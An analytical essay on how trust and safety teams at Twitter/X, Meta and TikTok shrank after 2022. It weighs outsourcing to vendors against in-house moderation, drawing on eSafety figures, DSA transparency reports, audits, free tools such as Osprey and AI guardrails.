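Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and immediately cut its workforce in half, as Blackwell (2025) recounts in *Content Moderation Futures*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later used its legal powers to demand staffing figures from before and after the purchase. These come from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024):

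| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Twitter's safety work clearly got weaker on at least two of the measures. The company lost specialists and took longer to answer reports of hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Users also filed about 23% more reports per day after the takeover, which may explain part of the delay.

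Outsourcing is a poor explanation for this decline, because contractors employed 96% of Twitter's moderators before the takeover and 98% afterwards. The share rose only because Twitter dismissed a larger proportion of its own moderators. The contractors also lost about 300 people, whereas their numbers should have grown if they had been taking over the work.

Twitter's deepest cuts were among engineers, who build and repair detection software. If the trust and safety total includes moderators, the number of staff in all other roles fell 63%, from 1,342 to 493. Twitter kept most of its moderators but lost most of the people who could improve the system. The cuts also made it slightly more dependent on contractors, so the new owner's cost-cutting best explains both changes.

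The amount of hate on the platform is weaker evidence about the team. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that the weekly number of antisemitic tweets in English roughly doubled after the takeover, according to eSafety. But Twitter had also let thousands of banned users return, and it told the regulator it gave them no extra scrutiny. Hate might also have increased with a full-strength team under the same policy.

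Years of outsourcing may still have made Twitter fragile, since a company with only 107 moderators of its own had few employees who knew the work first-hand. The figures can't rule this out because they begin the day before the takeover, long after Twitter first hired contractors.

### The other cuts of 2022 and 2023

Meta laid off 21,000 people, with a disproportionate effect on trust and safety, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. Its losses included a tool that let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles. In early 2023, the job site Indeed carried about 70% fewer advertisements for trust and safety jobs than in January 2022, Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams* reports. Sama was closing its Nairobi moderation centre in the same months. Platforms and their contractors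 were cutting back at the same time, which again suggests a common cause.

Besides financial pressure, platforms faced growing political pressure to stop removing misinformation about Covid and vaccines, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* A company that enforces fewer rules needs fewer people to enforce them, whether they work for the company or a vendor. The 33 moderation professionals who took part in Blackwell's workshops complained of chronic underinvestment and of business incentives that conflict with users' safety. Practitioners have an interest in larger safety budgets, but their account fits the staffing figures better than the explanation that vendors displaced employees.

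The layoffs seem to have helped vendors. Tech Policy Press reports that people interviewed for a history of the profession connected the two, and some specialists had already begun leaving large platforms for vendors or start-ups. An analysis of job advertisements from August 2021 to May 2023 found that hiring shifted from larger, established companies to newer ones. Much of the lost knowledge therefore moved to other employers, and a platform that had cut its team could later buy some of it back as a service.

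The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman worry that companies may replace action with paperwork, and they see the rise of vendors selling tools and compliance strategies as a sign of this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?*. Interviews with vendors' founders offer some support. The founders said that the EU's Digital Services Act had brought them fewer customers than many people expected, because smaller platforms mostly wanted consultants to help them file the right documents on time. But a platform that buys only paperwork help hasn't handed over its safety work, and it may never have done much of it.

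### Moderators by language

The Digital Services Act requires X to report its moderators by language. In late 2023, X reported 2,294 moderators, of whom 81 spoke German and one spoke Dutch, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). By its next report, X had cut the team by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. Polish was among the languages it dropped. In explaining the cuts, a representative quoted by Euronews (2024) didn't mention vendors, but said that X had hired more staff to disrupt threats and that automated tools were more effective than people.

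X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, apparently of 2024, lists 1,275 moderators, 44% fewer than the first count. Of these, 1,117 are listed under English and only one each under Italian and Bulgarian, so a single resignation could leave either language without a moderator.

According to the same document, X's own policy specialists and lawyers decide the hardest cases, and its policy staff train the reviewers, but the team that checks the quality of decisions is part of the vendor's team. At Cognizant's site in Phoenix, by contrast, Facebook's employees rechecked some of the contractor's audits. Unless X has other checks that it doesn't describe, it relies mainly on the vendor to identify the vendor's own mistakes.

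Comparisons between platforms also suggest that outsourcing is not the main cause of poor language coverage. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of material in each language. Relative to the amount of material, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language. YouTube and X had both used outside moderators for years, so something else, such as how much each company was willing to spend, must explain much of the difference between them.

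X's moderation coverage was limited even before the later cuts. In a simulation based on its 2023 staffing, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimated that human moderators could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish.

#### TikTok's shrinking team

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, 41% fewer, and software alone made 94.1% of its removals, according to Social Media Today.

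TikTok reduced its trust and safety staff in 2026 for a second year running, cutting jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). It also decided to close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees, including moderators (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Ireland and Spain, TikTok and Meta made cuts that affected hundreds of workers as they turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere, according to Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026).

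TikTok had already told its British staff in 2025 that some of their work would go to outside firms, so outsourcing was part of the changes there, unlike at Twitter. But TikTok announced the job cuts, the software and the move to outside firms as one plan, so the contractors can't have caused the decision to shrink the team. TikTok's headcount doesn't show whether the company is now less able to judge the contractors' work.

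#### Why the counts are hard to compare

Changes in how platforms count people can look like huge changes in staffing. A Danish government body collected the figures that eight platforms published in April 2024, in the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy's *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024). INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, from a network of groups that combat online hate, gives later figures for three of the companies:

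| Platform and language | Published April 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, English | 17,507 | 4,187 |
| Meta, Portuguese | 45 | 2,088 |
| TikTok, German | 837 | 532 |
| TikTok, Latvian | 10 | 22 |

YouTube probably didn't dismiss three quarters of its English-speaking moderators, because its later figures separately count 5,747 people who review material that needs no particular language, such as nudity. Meta's later figure includes people who review Portuguese posts from outside the EU, so it reflects Brazil as well as Portugal. TikTok's figures look more consistent, but it had also added moderators with no assigned language, and some of the lost German speakers may be among them. Platforms may also count a moderator who speaks several languages more than once.

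None of these early tables separates employees from contractors. The European Commission has since required a standard format that lists internal and external moderators separately, and it says platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026. After a few more rounds of reports, researchers should be able to see whether platforms lose language coverage after their share of contractors rises.

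Data from the platforms' standard transparency reports will need careful checking. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first such reports from eight platforms and found problems in all of them. Their main analyses don't cover staffing, but the platforms' figures for automated moderation show that a common format doesn't guarantee comparable data. YouTube reported that its systems for users' posts had a detection rate of 0.15%, while Facebook reported 52% and X 98.65%. It is much more likely that the companies measured different things than that X, after its deep staff cuts, was far better than Facebook at finding harmful posts.

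### What the auditors checked

The Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The consulting firm KPMG compared 23 of these audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG works in this market, so it benefits if platforms take audits seriously.

Auditors gave three platforms a negative opinion on their duty to publish staffing and accuracy figures, and gave seven a positive opinion with comments. The share of negative opinions fell from 31% to 14% in a year, so disclosure is improving. However, the duty covers only what a platform publishes, so a platform with no Danish-speaking moderators can pass if it reports that accurately.

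X's auditors found no single obligation that deserved a negative opinion. They gave X a negative overall opinion only because the Commission had so many investigations open. Someone who read only the audit wouldn't guess that X had lost so much of its safety staff.

Some findings come closer to measuring capacity. The share of negative audit opinions on how promptly platforms told users the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24% in the second year. Auditors also found that several platforms were slow to deal with reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports must by law get priority. Reasons included missing procedures and a lack of software to recognise those reports. These findings are signs of weak safety operations, but KPMG doesn't compare platforms that outsource heavily with those that don't. The second year's audits also covered some platforms for the first time,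 so the increase may not mean that any platform got worse.

### When buying adds capacity

Outsourcing has helped very small companies, such as a new forum with three employees, which have no safety team for a vendor to weaken. Before the early 2020s, such companies typically built no moderation tools until they reached a certain size, according to Tech Policy Press. They can now subscribe to tools that detect abuse, organise appeals and handle police requests.

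Even the largest platforms are better off sharing some work. Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns an image into a string of numbers, called a hash, that barely changes if someone resizes or slightly edits the image. A platform compares the hash of each upload with a database of hashes of child abuse images that investigators have identified. X uses hashes from the American child protection centre NCMEC, police forces and other platforms. No company could easily build such a database alone, because it would have to collect images that are illegal to possess in many countries, and it would miss images that only other platforms had found.

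PhotoDNA can't recognise new images, so platforms still need other software and people to find them. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, says in *Digital Services Act* that it uses standard hashing tools and spam filters, and that human staff read every report and appeal.

Facebook outsourced routine moderation decisions but kept investigations in-house. In 2018, when thousands of contractors reviewed its posts, its own investigators could still trace the Liberty Front Press network, which suggests that outsourcing does not always destroy expertise.

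Other platforms divided the work similarly. According to Tech Policy Press, they outsourced tasks once they could turn them into fixed procedures, starting with spam and pornography and adding terrorism by the mid-2010s. They kept decisions about new kinds of abuse in-house for longer. This loses less knowledge than outsourcing everything would, although the case of the moderators in Phoenix shows how much the rule writers can miss when the people reading posts work for another company.

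Platforms may find it harder to stay independent of newer vendors. Some sell what they call operating systems, which include the screens where moderators review posts, the tools for writing rules and the reports for regulators. A platform that wanted to leave would have to replace all of these at once. One of the professionals interviewed for the history project warned that early decisions of this kind are hard to reverse, and said that PhotoDNA had set the pattern for later shared databases on terrorism. Dependence on a vendor is probably the most plausible way for outsourcing itself to weaken a company's own safety team. So far the evidence consists of practitioners' warnings, without measurements of how platforms fared when they tried to switch.

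### Free tools and the choice between building and buying

ROOST, the non-profit behind the Osprey rules engine, presents its tools as an alternative to both expensive vendor software and complex internal systems (ROOST, 2025). With Osprey, a company's staff write their own rules. The online shop, for example, could write one that flags any telephone number appearing in more than five reviews from accounts less than a day old. A second tool, Coop, gives moderators a screen for reviewing what the rules have flagged. Companies run Coop themselves, and a full version came out in June 2026 (ROOST, *Coop 1.0*).

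Free moderation tools make it worthwhile for smaller companies to do the work in-house. As an invented example, suppose a vendor charges a forum £1 for every 1,000 posts it checks. Running free tools instead would cost £50,000 a year for half an engineer's time and some servers, so the forum would save money by switching once it had more than 50 million posts a year. If it had to build the software from scratch with a team costing £600,000 a year, it would need more than 600 million.

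Free tools also require a company to keep some expertise, because somebody has to write the rules and notice when they stop working. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, points out that each platform retains its own policy decisions. This is an advantage over a vendor's default settings for a company that wants to keep understanding its own abuse problems. A company with nobody to do the work would be better off paying a vendor than installing Osprey and leaving it unmaintained.

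Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Discord also paid the contractor 5CA to help with customer support, so it did some of its safety work itself and outsourced other parts. Classifying whole companies as "outsourced" or "in-house" would hide this mix.

ROOST depends on its backers, who gave it $27 million at launch, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. If they lost interest, users could keep running the software but would have to find someone else to maintain it.

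### AI developers and the companies that rely on them

Anthropic and OpenAI train their own filters and employ investigators who look for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic is also a customer of Alice, and OpenAI hired Sama to label the examples for an early filter. OpenAI has since built several more filters itself and now teaches other companies to use them. At a child safety event described in the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, it helped participants test its moderation service and its free filter, gpt-oss-safeguard.

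These cases show that a company can buy safety work and build expertise at the same time. They are less useful for predicting what will happen to other buyers, because both developers have plenty of money and employ people who already understand how filters work. Having an in-house team also doesn't guarantee a good product, as OpenAI's moderation service did badly on manipulation in the *BELLS-O* test.

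The skills this work needs are also unusually hard to find in one person. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) identifies a significant barrier between the expertise of trust and safety analysts, who understand abuse, and the technical skill needed to write prompts, adapt models and design AI agents. A developer can have both kinds of people work together. A platform that kept its analysts but dismissed most of its engineers, as Twitter did, would have trouble building its own guardrail and might have to buy one because of those cuts.

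Most ordinary deployers start from an even weaker position. The online shop never had anyone who studied jailbreaks, so buying a guardrail can't have replaced such staff. But the shop may treat the guardrail as a reason never to learn about jailbreaks.

The shop could keep some ability to judge the guardrail itself with little work. In the first example of the shop's weekly traffic, about one in every 970 messages that the guardrail let through was harmful. An employee who read 100 of the let-through messages each week, at 30 seconds each, would spend 50 minutes a week and find about five harmful ones a year. That is too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but the employee would learn what kinds of attack get through, and finding five in a single month would be a good reason to call the vendor.
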